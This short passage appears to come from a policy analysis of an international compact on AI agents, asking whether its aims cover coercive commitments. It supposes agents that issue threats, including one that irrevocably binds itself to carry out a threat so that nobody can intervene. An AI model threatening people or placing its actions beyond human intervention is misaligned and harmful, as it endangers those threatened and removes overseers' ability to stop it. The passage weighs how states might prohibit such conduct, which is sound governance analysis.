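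The compact's aims do not mention coercive commitments, and the first aim would rule out only some of them. An agent that has irrevocably bound itself to carry out a threat would violate that aim, because nobody could intervene. The aim would not cover an agent that threatens others on its developer's orders and stops when told to, because that agent is doing what its developer wants. To cover that case, states would have to agree that the threat itself is a violation, whoever ordered it.
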